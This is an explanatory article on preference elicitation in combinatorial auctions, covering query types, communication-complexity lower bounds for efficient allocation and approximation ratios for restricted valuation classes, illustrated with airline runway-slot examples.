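# The Preference Bottleneck and Combinatorial Preference Elicitation with Many Agents

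## What is the preference bottleneck?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people or organisations want so that someone else, often a computer program, can choose well on their behalf. The preference bottleneck is the difficulty of getting enough of that information when there are too many possible outcomes to evaluate one by one. For example, if an airport sells three runway slots and lets airlines bid on any combination of them, an airline has to value seven combinations to state its preferences in full: each slot alone, the three pairs, and all three together. Ten slots give 1,023 combinations, and thirty give 1,073,741,823. An airline that spent one minute on each of the combinations of thirty slots would need about two thousand years.

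Economists call this a combinatorial auction, in which bidders may bid on bundles (sets of items) as well as on single items. Governments sell radio spectrum and offshore wind sites this way. According to *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2022), one format, the combinatorial clock auction, has raised more than $20 billion from spectrum licences, so even a one-percentage-point gain in efficiency would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper also gives 100 questions per bidder as an example of a practical limit. For thirty items, that is about one question for every ten million bundles.

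Calling preference elicitation a "bottleneck" implies that it is a greater obstacle than the other parts of a combinatorial auction. The other obvious obstacle is winner determination, the computation that decides which bids to accept, which is hard in theory. But Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, judged communication the worse obstacle in practice. By then, software could find the best set of winners for hundreds of items and thousands of bids, while simulations of elicitation had handled only about a dozen items. Parkes (2004), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, had already called elicitation "perhaps the key bottleneck" to using combinatorial auctions, since a fast algorithm for choosing winners does not help if bidders cannot manage the bidding.

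With thirty items, there are about a billion numbers to communicate. They fill a few gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can send, so Nisan and Segal overstate the problem when they say this is beyond any machine as well as any human. The difficulty at thirty items is producing the numbers. At a hundred items there are more than 10^30 bundles, so sending the numbers is infeasible too. Nisan and Segal proved that in the worst case the amount of communication grows exponentially with the number of items, whatever form the communication takes.

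### Items, bundles and valuations

Suppose two airlines bid for the three slots. Slot A is for landing at nine o'clock, and B and C are for taking off at ten and half past ten. Airline 1 wants to fly a plane in and out. Airline 2 needs one extra slot and does not mind which. The made-up values below are in thousands of dollars.

| Bundle | Airline 1 | Airline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
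| C | 3 | 4 |
| A and B | 10 | 4 |
| A and C | 9 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 11 | 4 |

Each column is a valuation, a function v that gives an agent's value for every bundle. With m items there are 2^m bundles, including the empty bundle, which is worth nothing, so a full valuation takes 2^m − 1 numbers. Most authors also assume free disposal, which means that an extra item never makes a bundle worth less, because the agent can throw it away.

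The outcome space is the set of all possible results of the decision, here every division of the slots between the airlines. There are n^m ways to divide all m items among n agents, so there are eight divisions here. A valuation over bundles covers all eight only because the model assumes that an airline is indifferent to what its rival gets. An airline that would pay to keep a rival out of the ten o'clock slot has preferences over whole divisions, which the table above cannot represent.

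For Airline 1, slots A and B are complements because they are worth 10 together but only 5 in total separately. B and C are substitutes, worth 4 together but 6 in total separately, because the plane can take off only once. Auction theorists also use a stricter definition of "substitutes", which Parkes states in terms of prices. Under this definition, when some prices rise, the bidder must still want the items it wanted before whose prices did not change. Airline 1's valuation does not meet this condition, because if A becomes too expensive, the airline no longer wants B either, unless B costs 3 or less.

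Utility in this model is quasilinear, meaning it equals value minus payment. If Airline 1 gets A and B for 6, its utility is 10 − 6 = 4. Under this assumption, every agent's utility is measured in money and there are no budget limits, so an airline that values a bundle at 10 can pay up to 10. Payments move money between bidders and seller without changing the total, so the aim is to maximise welfare, the sum of the agents' values for what they receive. The best division here gives A and B to Airline 1 and C to Airline 2, for a welfare of 14. Giving A and C to Airline 1 and B to Airline 2 yields 13. Efficiency is achieved welfare as a share of the maximum, so the second division is 13/14, or about 93 per cent, efficient. Selling all three slots to Airline 1 yields a welfare of 11, or about 79 per cent efficiency.

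### One user or many

The phrase "preference bottleneck" comes from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier's work on automated decision support, meaning software that recommends or makes decisions for a user. His 2002 paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, describes elicitation as a key problem in putting such systems into use. The main text is a survey he wrote with Darius Braziunas, *Elicitation of Factored Utilities* (2008). His 2009 lecture slides, *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, include a page headed "The Preference Bottleneck in AI". There he starts from decision theory, which prescribes a choice once the designer knows the available actions, their likely results and the user's utilities. Designers usually lack the utilities, which vary far more from one user to the next than the workings of the world do. For example, software that recommends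 cars can use the same model of how cars perform for every customer, but it has to find out what each customer wants.

That first form of the problem has one user and many possible outcomes, because each outcome has many attributes. One of Boutilier's test problems is choosing a rental car described by 26 variables, which allow 61 billion configurations. *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase a little more narrowly, for the point at which learning preferences by pairwise comparison over a large set of alternatives becomes "impracticable or extremely costly". Its main application is public housing in Los Angeles County, where an estimated 58,000 people were homeless and about 22,000 housing resources were available. Each allocation policy balances fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation differently,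 and the officials responsible found it hard to say in advance which balance they wanted. This is still a single-user elicitation problem, even though the policy affects the whole county, because the system serves one decision-maker, the housing authority.

The second form has many agents, whose preferences must be combined by a mechanism, a set of rules that turns their reports into a decision. Boutilier's research page, *Craig Boutilier's Research Interests*, covers this form under a separate heading, mechanism design, where in classical theory every participant must reveal all of its preferences. Several agents are harder to question than one, and not only because there are more valuations to learn. Whether a question to one agent is useful depends on what the others have answered. For example, nobody needs to know what Airline 1 would pay for C alone once it is clear that C will go elsewhere.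 The agents' answers must also be on a common scale. And an agent who competes with others may have reason to distort its answers or keep them private, whereas a customer looking for a rental car gains nothing by misleading the software that helps with the search.

### What a question costs

Much of the work of answering an auctioneer's question comes before the bidder replies. Parkes gives the example of an airline valuing a combination of slots. It has to work out which flights it could schedule, how it would market them and what fares they would earn, then do the same for the next combination. Reporting each value is usually much less work. If each question depends on earlier answers, the process also takes up bidders' and the auctioneer's time, because it must wait for those answers. Choosing the next question takes computation too, since the auctioneer's software may have to solve an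 optimisation problem to find a useful one.

Participants also lose privacy when they reveal their preferences. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, observe that bidders may want to hide their valuations to protect their long-term competitive position. In financial markets, the harm can come within minutes. In the venues studied in *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026), where large investors trade with one another, answering a query may reveal an investor's return forecast, hedging motive or pressure to sell a holding, and other traders can act on that information before the trade takes place.

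These burdens have no common unit, and researchers mostly count questions or bits because those are easy to count. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026), which concerns elections with several winners, notes that the burden of ranking candidates depends on the mental effort involved and is harder to quantify than that of answering a yes-or-no question about one candidate.

The number of bits a bidder sends can be a very poor measure of the effort needed to answer. Suppose the auctioneer announces a price for each of thirty slots and asks an airline which bundle it wants most. The airline can reply in thirty bits, one for each slot, but without a shortcut it has to compare more than a billion bundles to find the answer. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, count that exchange as one query and state that their model puts no limit on the players'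 computation. Conversely, a company whose planning software already computes the value of any bundle can send a million numbers with little effort. Theorems about communication therefore give lower bounds on only one kind of effort, and a procedure that requires little communication may still require more work than people can do.

### The kinds of question

Four types of query recur in the literature, and the three-slot auction gives an example of each.

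In a value query, the auctioneer asks an agent what a bundle is worth. Asked what it would pay for A and B, Airline 1 answers 10. The answer fills in one entry in the table and, under free disposal, limits others. For example, if all three slots together are worth 11 to the airline, no smaller bundle can be worth more than 11. Value queries are demanding because the airline must give an exact figure when it may have only a rough idea.

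A demand query asks which bundle the agent wants most at given prices. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) defines the answer as a set S that maximises v(S) minus the sum of the prices of the items in S. Suppose the auctioneer prices each slot at 3 and asks Airline 1 which slots it wants. Airline 1 answers A and B, which are worth 10 to it and cost 6, leaving a surplus of 4. A and C would leave a surplus of 3, and all three slots would leave 2. The auctioneer can infer from the answer that A and B are worth at least 6 together, that A and C are worth no more than A and B, and that adding C to A and B is worth at most 3. The answer carries so much information because it shows that no other bundle would give Airline 1 a larger surplus at these prices.

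In a comparison query, an agent says which of two outcomes it prefers. For example, Airline 1 is asked, "Would you rather have A and B, or A and C?" It chooses A and B, which gives a single inequality between its values for the two bundles. Hudson and Sandholm call this an order query and suggest it for bidders who would struggle to put a figure on either bundle but can easily tell which is better. Their simulations used an assumed, unmeasured ratio in which an order query takes a tenth as much effort as a value query.

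A bound query asks whether an outcome is worth more or less than some amount. For example, when asked "Are A and C worth more than 8 to you?", Airline 1 says yes. Where no money is involved, Boutilier asks whether someone would prefer the outcome for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The query then varies p instead of the amount. Hudson and Sandholm propose a looser version for auctions, in which the auctioneer asks a bidder to spend a little more time tightening an upper or lower bound on a bundle's value. In their model, spending a fraction d of the time needed to find the exact value gives a lower bound of √d times that value. A quarter of the time therefore gives a lower bound of half the true value, and for most bundles the auctioneer can stop there.

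Comparison and bound queries are easier for people, though people make mistakes with both, and each answer gives little information. Demand queries give the most. Blumrosen and Nisan show that a modest number of demand queries can simulate any value query, while replacing one demand query may take exponentially many value queries. The format is familiar, since a shopper who looks at price tags and fills a basket answers a demand query without noticing, but familiarity does not make comparing bundles any easier when there are thirty interdependent items.

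There are many variants of these queries. A marginal-value query asks how much one more item would add to a bundle's value (B adds 8 for an airline that already holds A). An indirect-utility query asks how much surplus the agent would get at given prices, but not which bundle it would buy. A sorting query asks the agent to put a whole list of bundles in order. A rank query asks which bundle comes second, for example, in the agent's ordering. Hudson and Sandholm consider rank queries unrealistic because the agent would probably have to value and sort every bundle first.

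Bidders can also volunteer information. In an XOR bid, a bidder lists bundles with values, and each bundle's value is the highest value listed for any bundle it contains. Airline 2 needs three entries, one for each single slot with a value of 4, and the other four values follow. Airline 1 needs all seven, because each of its bundles is worth more than any smaller bundle inside it. A compact notation shortens the message when the valuation has a simple pattern, but the airline still has to discover its valuation before it can write the message.

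### Why a ranking is often not enough

Hudson and Sandholm point out that an auctioneer cannot maximise welfare by asking only comparison questions, even if these are the easiest to answer, because rankings do not show how one agent's gain compares with another's loss. Suppose Airline 1 valued the three slots together at 16 instead of 11. Its ranking of the bundles would not change, so it would answer every comparison query the same way. But the best decision would now be to give Airline 1 all three slots, for a welfare of 16 instead of 14.

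In an auction, money provides a common scale for comparing agents' preferences. But it measures willingness to pay, so a rich agent's mild wish can outweigh a poor agent's urgent need. For reasons like this, voting systems and many schemes for allocating university courses avoid payments and have to rely on rankings or an artificial currency instead.

Even with a single user, strength of preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. A traveller may prefer a direct flight to one with a connection, and either to being stranded overnight. That order does not settle whether to book the connection or gamble on a standby seat on the direct flight. The choice depends on how much worse the connection is than the direct flight, relative to how bad it is to be stranded. Braziunas and Boutilier argue for eliciting numerical utilities partly for this reason. Numerical utilities also help determine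 when to stop asking questions, because an ordering alone does not show whether the current recommendation is slightly or disastrously worse than the best one.

The auctioneer can identify the best division without complete or exact values. Suppose it already knows that Airline 2 values any set of one or more slots at 4. Airline 1 then has to say only that it prefers A and B to A and C, that it prefers A and B to B and C, and that adding C to A and B is worth less than 4 to it. Together with free disposal, these three answers prove that the division worth 14 is the best of the eight, without Airline 1 stating any of its values. But an auctioneer who has not seen the table has no simple way of knowing in advance which three questions to ask.

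## How much must agents communicate to reach an efficient outcome?

In the three-slot auction, three well-chosen answers prove that one division is the best of eight. With more items, a proof that short may not exist. Nisan and Segal showed that to find the best division, some pairs of bidders must communicate at least as much as it would take to state one bidder's full valuation. This bound holds even if an adviser who already knows both valuations chooses what to say.

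### Counting bits

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science that Andrew Yao pioneered, studies how many bits parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds only part of the input. In an auction, for example, each bidder knows only its own valuation. The parties follow a protocol, which fixes who speaks at each point and what that party sends, given its own valuation and the messages so far. The transcript is the full record of the bits sent, and it determines who gets what. A protocol's worst-case length is the number of bits in its longest transcript, and the communication complexity of a problem is the smallest worst-case length of any protocol that solves it.

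With m items and n bidders, the amount of communication is polynomial if it stays below a product of fixed powers of m and n, such as m²n, and exponential if it grows like 2^m. For 40 items and 10 bidders, m²n is 16,000, while 2^m is about a trillion.

In this model, agents are honest, have unlimited computing power, and can send any message. A lower bound therefore applies to value queries, demand queries, bids in any notation, and any kind of query not yet invented.

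### A proof for two bidders

Suppose there are two bidders and m items, where m is even. Each bidder values a bundle at 0 if it has fewer than m/2 items and at 1 if it has more than m/2. A bundle of exactly m/2 items is worth 0 or 1, depending on the bidder. With four items A, B, C and D, only the values of the six pairs can vary, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible valuations. In general, there are C(m, m/2) bundles of exactly m/2 items, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m.

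Now give each valuation v a partner, its dual v*, defined by

v*(S) = 1 − v(M \ S),

where M is the set of all items and M \ S is everything outside S. The dual belongs to the same family. If S has fewer than m/2 items, the rest has more than m/2, so v*(S) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the other cases work the same way. A bidder with v* likes a half-size bundle exactly when a bidder with v dislikes the other half.

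If bidder 1 has valuation v and gets S, and bidder 2 has valuation v* and gets the rest, welfare is v(S) + v*(M \ S) = v(S) + 1 − v(S) = 1. This holds for every S, so every division of the items between these two bidders is efficient.

Let u be a different valuation in the family, and suppose that the pairs (v, v*) and (u, u*) produce the same transcript. Now suppose that bidder 1 has v and bidder 2 has u*. Bidder 1's first message depends only on v, so it matches the shared transcript. Bidder 2's reply depends only on u* and that message, so it matches too, and the same reasoning applies to every later message. The pair (v, u*) therefore produces the same transcript, and so does (u, v*). All four pairs end with the same division, in which bidder 1 gets some bundle S.

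That division cannot be efficient for both crossed pairs. Its welfare is v(S) + 1 − u(S) for (v, u*) and u(S) + 1 − v(S) for (u, v*), which add up to 2. But v and u differ on some half-size bundle T, and we can assume that v(T) = 1 and u(T) = 0, swapping the names if necessary. Giving T to bidder 1 in the pair (v, u*) yields 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so an efficient protocol must reach 2 for that pair. The welfare for (u, v*) is then 0, although giving all the items to one bidder would yield 1. So no two of the original pairs can share a transcript.

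In the four-item case, suppose a bidder with valuation v likes only the pair AB, and a bidder with valuation u likes no pair. The only efficient division for (v, u*) gives A and B to bidder 1, but that division is the worst possible one for (u, v*).

| Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Welfare if bidder 1 gets A and B | Best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | v* | 1 | 1 |
| u | u* | 1 | 1 |
| v | u* | 2 | 2 |
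| u | v* | 0 | 1 |

Since each of the 2^C(m, m/2) pairs needs its own transcript, some transcript has at least C(m, m/2) bits. This bound is 6 bits for 4 items, 252 for 10 and 184,756 for 20, and it nearly quadruples with every two items added. It is almost exact for this family, because bidder 1 can send its value for every half-size bundle, and bidder 2 can then work out the best division and announce it in m more bits. When values can be any numbers, not just 0 and 1, Nisan and Segal's bound is 2^m − 1 numbers, which is again a full description of one bidder's valuation.

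The adviser cannot shorten the exchange either. Suppose the adviser announces a message to prove that a division is efficient, and each bidder accepts or rejects it by checking its own valuation. If the pairs (v, v*) and (u, u*) both accept the same message, the crossed pairs accept it too, which leads to the same contradiction. Searching for the right questions is therefore only part of the difficulty.

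### Settling for less than the best

For this family, accepting a slightly worse division does not lower the bound of C(m, m/2) bits. Welfare is always a whole number, so when the best division yields 2, a protocol that guarantees more than half the maximum must also reach 2. The same proof therefore applies to every guarantee above one half.

With two bidders, guaranteeing half the maximum total value takes little communication. Each bidder states its value for all the items together, and the higher bidder gets everything. In the best division, neither bidder's share is worth more to it than all the items are to the winner, so the winner's value is at least half the maximum. With 40 items, raising the guarantee from 50 to 51 per cent increases the communication required from two numbers to at least 137,846,528,820 bits, or about 17 gigabytes. Nisan and Segal calculate that a typist would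 need 164 years to enter that many bits.

With n bidders and m items, selling everything as one lot guarantees 1/n of the maximum total value. Nisan and Segal prove that any better guarantee takes at least ln 2 · exp(m/(2n²) − 2 ln n) bits. This bound is exponential in m for a fixed number of bidders, but it is weak at realistic sizes, since it is less than one bit for five bidders and a hundred items. The two-bidder bound still applies to larger auctions, because the other bidders may want nothing. So a guarantee above one half takes an impractical amount of communication however many bidders take part, and only guarantees between 1/n and one half depend on the weaker formula.

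Nisan and Segal show that, for some probability distributions over valuations, achieving higher expected welfare than the single-lot sale takes an exponential expected number of bits. This result allows the bidders' valuations to be correlated. For two bidders with independent valuations, they show the weaker result that 99.5 per cent of the maximum expected welfare cannot always be reached with little communication. They do not claim that either kind of distribution is realistic.

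### Efficient protocols reveal prices

Nisan and Segal's second result concerns what the messages contain. Any protocol that finds an efficient division also reveals prices that support it, whether or not the designer had prices in mind. Prices support a division if they meet two conditions:

- Each agent's own bundle gives it at least as much surplus, at the prices it faces, as any other bundle.
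- No other division would bring the seller more revenue at these prices.

Surplus and revenue add up to welfare, so a division that meets both conditions has the highest possible welfare. In the three-slot auction, a price of 3 for each slot supports the best division. Airline 1 wants A and B, Airline 2 is content with C, and the seller collects 9 however it divides the slots.

Prices this simple do not always exist. Suppose there are two slots, Airline 1 will pay 3 for both but nothing for one, and Airline 2 will pay 2 for either slot and nothing extra for a second. The best division gives both slots to Airline 1. With one price per slot, each slot must cost at least 2 to keep Airline 2 from wanting it, but then the pair costs at least 4, which is more than Airline 1 will pay. If the pair has its own price of 2.5 but both airlines face the same price list, the seller could earn 4 by selling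 the slots one by one instead. The prices have to differ between airlines as well. If Airline 1 faces a price of 0 for a single slot and 2.5 for the pair, and Airline 2 faces a price of 2 for any bundle, both conditions hold. The theorem is about prices that are personalised (each agent has its own list) and nonlinear (a bundle's price need not be the sum of its items' prices).

The proof constructs the prices from the transcript. Suppose a transcript ends by giving agent i the bundle S_i. For every other bundle T, the proof sets the price of T minus the price of S_i equal to the largest difference between agent i's values for T and S_i under any valuation consistent with the transcript. The first condition then holds. If the second failed, some other division would have a higher total price. One could then choose a consistent valuation for each agent whose value differences are close enough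 to the price differences to make that other division more efficient. By the crossing argument, these valuations together produce the same transcript, so the protocol would have picked an inefficient division.

The theorem also gives another proof of the lower bound. When a bidder with v faces a bidder with v*, every division is equally good, so the price differences between bundles must equal the differences in the bidder's own values. Each valuation therefore needs its own price list, and a protocol that can announce any of these lists needs as many bits as one that transmits the valuations.

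Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices summarise local knowledge too vast for anyone to send to a central planner. Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved a version of this for convex economies, roughly those where goods are divisible and people prefer mixtures to extremes. In these economies, a market with one price per good uses messages containing the fewest numbers of any efficient mechanism that satisfies a continuity condition. That condition excludes messages about indivisible items, so these results do not cover combinatorial auctions. In a later chapter, Segal describes the price theorem as a formal version of Hayek's insight. But when items are indivisible and bidders' valuations are unrestricted, there can be as many supporting prices as bundles, so the prices no longer summarise anything.

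### What the bounds leave open

All these lower bounds depend on valuations with no pattern. In the family of valuations used to prove them, learning that a bidder likes one bundle of half the items reveals nothing about its opinion of the same bundle with one item swapped. An airline's valuation comes from its fleet, timetable and fare forecasts, so it is unlikely to be this erratic. If the airline calculates its values with a short program, it could send the program. An airline whose managers judge each bundle by experience cannot do that, but their judgements probably have some pattern too.

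Nisan and Segal compare their result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule has certain desirable properties for all possible preferences. Arrow's theorem led researchers to ask which rules work for which preferences. Nisan and Segal want auction designers to similarly specify the valuations for which a proposed auction performs well. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2025) conclude that real auctions with more than a modest number of items cannot guarantee efficiency, so designers should aim for the best result from a limited number of questions.

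The price theorem also assumes full efficiency, and in some settings accepting slightly less greatly reduces communication. Suppose the m items are identical and bidders care only about how many they get. Finding an exact solution still requires communicating m numbers in the worst case. But a bidder who rounds its values to the nearest hundredth of its maximum only has to state the quantities at which the rounded value rises. With 1,000 items, each quantity takes ten bits, so a hundred quantities take about 1,000 bits. For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of m.

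Limits on who can use which item may reduce the communication needed, even when valuations are otherwise arbitrary. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, study auctions in which only two bidders can use each item. They represent bidders as points in a graph and each item as a line between two of them. If the graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops, a protocol can find the exact optimum with little communication. A bidder with only one item tells its neighbour what that item is worth to it. The neighbour calculates the highest welfare for that part of the tree with and without the item that connects it to the next bidder, and passes on both numbers. The calculation may take exponential time for a bidder with many neighbours, but the messages stay short. If the graph can have loops, the problem can be as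 hard as it is without limits on who can use each item.

### Ratios for restricted valuations

The usual way to restrict valuations is to limit how items may complement one another. In the table below, each class contains the ones beneath it, and the ratios are the best that cooperating agents can guarantee with polynomial communication. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) and *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) summarise these results. The known guarantees are much worse for deterministic mechanisms that must also give agents an incentive to be honest.

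| Class | Condition on the valuation | Approximation ratio | Guaranteed share of maximum welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | An extra item never lowers a bundle's value | Order of √m | Order of 1/√m |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values | 2 | 50% |
| XOS | A bundle is worth its highest total on any of several lists of item values | e/(e − 1), about 1.58 | 63% |
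| Submodular | An item adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it | Between 1.225 and 1.582 | Between 63% and 82% |
| Gross substitutes | A price rise for some items never makes the bidder drop the others | 1 | 100% |

Nisan and Segal describe a simple procedure by Daniel Lehmann and colleagues that achieves the ratio of √m for general valuations. In each round, every bidder who hasn't yet won anything names the bundle of remaining items with the highest value divided by the square root of the number of items in it. The bidder with the highest figure receives its bundle and leaves, and the others repeat the step. With a hundred items, this guarantees at least a tenth of the maximum welfare, but selling everything as one lot gives a better guarantee if there are fewer than ten bidders.

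Subadditive valuations rule out complements, which excludes the hard family above, where two worthless bundles can combine into one worth 1. Qiu and colleagues restore the difficulty with a small change, using bidders who value any non-empty bundle at 1 and any bundle that contains one of their favourites at 2. These valuations are subadditive because 2 is no more than 1 + 1. The favourites come from a long list of ways to divide the items among the n bidders, chosen so that bundles from two different divisions always overlap. If one division on the list gives every bidder a favourite, welfare is 2n. If no two bidders have favourites from the same division, at most one of them can get a favourite, and welfare is at most n + 1. Telling these cases apart takes exponential communication, and the ratio 2n/(n + 1) approaches 2 as the number of bidders grows.

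An XOS valuation (not the same as an XOR bid) suits an airline that could run any of several timetables. Each timetable gives every slot a value, and a bundle is worth its total under the best timetable. To reach the ratio for this class, the protocol first finds the best allocation in which bidders may hold fractions of bundles. Each bidder then draws one bundle at random, with probabilities equal to those fractions. Several bidders may draw the same item, while other items are drawn by nobody. In the worst case, each of the n bidders draws a given item with probability 1/n, so at least one bidder draws it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. That probability is 3/4 for two bidders, which gives a ratio of 4/3, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as n grows.

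The submodular class is the only one in the table without a settled ratio. Submodular bidders have diminishing returns, and a simple protocol guarantees them at least half the maximum total value. It offers the items one at a time and gives each to the bidder who reports the highest extra value for it, so 10 bidders and 30 items require only 300 numbers. Nisan and Segal proved that near-perfect efficiency still requires a lot of communication. For 20 items, any guarantee above 97.5 per cent takes at least 184,755 bits. Their method required hidden differences in value small enough to preserve diminishing returns, so it could not rule out guaranteeing, for example, 95 per cent with little communication when there are many items.

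*On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012) constructs submodular valuations with exponentially many "peaks", which are bundles worth noticeably more than others of the same size. Finding peaks that fit together takes exponential communication, so no protocol that uses less can guarantee more than 1 − 1/(2e), or about 82 per cent, of the optimal welfare. *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries* (Feige and Vondrák, 2010) improves the guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, but Qiu and colleagues put the improvement at only 0.00001, so nearly all of the gap between 63 and 82 per cent remains.

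Settling for a locally optimal division instead of the best one does not avoid the problem. A division is locally optimal if moving any single item from one bidder to another would not raise welfare. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan, 2018) proved that finding such a division takes exponential communication even when all valuations are submodular.

Valuations that satisfy gross substitutes, the strict definition of substitutes from the previous section, are the exception. For these valuations, one price per item is always enough to support an efficient division. Nisan and Segal describe a protocol that finds such prices with polynomial communication. At each step, it announces item prices and a target surplus for each bidder, and bidders report a bundle that would beat their target, if there is one. Each reported bundle rules out some of the remaining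 combinations of prices and targets.

### Why easily described bidders make the problem harder

Qiu and colleagues studied auctions in which some bidders are succinct, meaning they can describe their whole valuation briefly. The simplest kind is a single-minded bidder, who wants one particular bundle and values anything that does not contain it at 0. If all the bidders were succinct, they could report their full valuations, which would be enough to find the best division. But adding succinct bidders to an auction with other kinds of bidder makes the best ratio worse. As the numbers of bidders grow, it rises from 2 to 3 for subadditive bidders and from e/(e − 1) to 2 for XOS bidders.

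Their construction for XOS bidders arranges the items in rows and columns. One of their illustrations has four rows and six columns, which could represent four airports and six hours. Each airport has one local airline, which wants slots only there. Several pairs of hours would suit the airline, but it can use only one pair. Six national carriers each want one particular hour at all four airports. The values are scaled so that the local airlines can reach a total welfare of 1 on their own, and so can the national carriers.

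No two local airlines want the same slot. Without the national carriers, the auctioneer could maximize welfare by giving each local airline every slot at its own airport. With them, welfare depends on whether the local airlines choose the same hours. If hours five and six are on every local airline's list, the best division gives those two hours to the local airlines and the other four to national carriers, and welfare is 1 + 4/6, or about 1.67. If the local airlines choose different pairs that together cover all six hours, no national carrier gets what it wants, and welfare is only 1.

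With six hours there are only fifteen pairs, so the airlines could compare lists quickly. In the full construction the lists are exponentially long, and each set on them covers a small share ε of the hours. The sets are spread so evenly that giving the local airlines a share δ of the hours yields them a welfare of only about δ, unless they find a set they have in common. The national carriers get about 1 − δ from the rest, so the total stays close to 1 whatever δ is. A common set would raise the total to 2 − ε, but finding one takes exponential communication. This is true even though everyone knows exactly what the national carriers want, because the missing information is in the local airlines' lists.

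For subadditive bidders, Qiu and colleagues put a second problem inside each column. These bidders compete for the items there, and polynomial communication can secure only about half of their potential welfare. The values are set so that the subadditive bidders could reach a welfare of 2 and the single-minded bidders 1. The best division yields almost 3, while a protocol with polynomial communication gets about 1. The construction works only if the problem inside a column stays hard when few of the subadditive bidders are active there, because a protocol could otherwise spread them across the columns. The problem stays hard in this case for subadditive valuations but not for XOS valuations, so the XOS ratio stops at 2.

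The ratios cannot be worse than this, because there are protocols that achieve them. For subadditive bidders, the protocol finds the best division among the succinct bidders alone and a division among the subadditive bidders that achieves at least half of their maximum welfare, then keeps the better one. If the succinct bidders account for a share x of the maximum welfare, the result achieves at least the larger of x and (1 − x)/2 of that maximum, which is never below one third. For XOS bidders, the protocol treats all the succinct bidders as one large bidder and draws bundles at random as before. Part of a bundle may be worthless to a single-minded bidder, so the large bidder receives its bundle whole, with probability one half. Each XOS bidder still has at least a one-half chance of getting each item it drew.

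The increase requires many bidders of both kinds. Ten single-minded bidders allow only 1,024 combinations of winners, so a protocol can try them all and keep the old ratio. Qiu and colleagues' general formula is 3(1 − 4/∛a), where a is the number of subadditive bidders. It exceeds the old ratio of 2 only when a is greater than 1,728. For XOS bidders, the threshold is about 7,000. Separate proofs cover small numbers of subadditive or XOS bidders but establish much smaller increases. With three subadditive bidders and many single-minded ones, the best ratio is between 2.06 and 2.33. With two or more XOS bidders, the proven increase is 0.001.

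## How many queries does it take to learn a valuation?

The exponential lower bounds come from valuations with no pattern, but some bidders have much simpler valuations. Suppose Airline 3 would pay 10 for slots A and B together, or 6 for slot C. An XOR bid with two entries can express this valuation. The airline's managers may never have written those entries down, but they can answer questions about particular bundles. The number of questions the auctioneer needs to reconstruct the valuation depends on the valuation's form and the kinds of questions allowed.

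### Valuations as functions to be learned

Computational learning theory had a model for this problem before auction researchers studied it. In exact learning, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced, a learner tries to identify an unknown function, the target, by asking questions about it. The learner knows only which class of functions the target belongs to. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and receives the target's value for it. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the function and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input where the guess is wrong.

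*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) and *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) connected this model to auctions. The target is a bidder's valuation, the inputs are bundles, and a value query is a membership query. Equivalence queries have no such obvious counterpart, because no bidder can check a guess about a billion bundles one by one. Blum and colleagues consider such queries unnatural in an auction.

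Lahaie and Parkes showed that a demand query can take the place of an equivalence query. Suppose the auctioneer prices every bundle at its current guess of what the bundle is worth to the bidder. If the guess is right, the bidder gains nothing by buying. If the bidder wants a bundle at these prices, the auctioneer has undervalued that bundle, which makes it a counterexample. The bidder won't buy a bundle that the auctioneer has overvalued, so this simple version of the test works only when the guess is never too high.

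### Replacing one kind of query with another

A series of demand queries, each with one price per item, can replace a value query. Suppose the auctioneer knows only that Airline 1's values in the three-slot auction are whole numbers from 0 to 15. To find the value of A and B together, the auctioneer makes A free, prices C above 15 and varies the price of B. The airline takes A in any case and adds B only if B costs less than the 8 it adds to the value of A. Prices of 7.5, 11.5, 9.5 and 8.5 are enough to find that figure, because each answer halves the remaining range. The auctioneer then prices both B and C above 15, varies the price of A, and learns from four more queries that A alone is worth 2. A and B together are therefore worth 10.

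Blumrosen and Nisan prove that this method takes at most mb demand queries for m items, where b is the number of binary digits needed to write a value. They set the prices of unwanted items at infinity. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) shows that any price above the bidder's value for all the items together is high enough, and extends the search to fractional values. The method is efficient in theory, but with thirty items and ten-digit binary values, replacing one value query can take 300 demand queries. If every bundle can have its own price, ten demand queries are enough, because the auctioneer can set prohibitively high prices for all the other bundles and search directly for the value of the remaining one.

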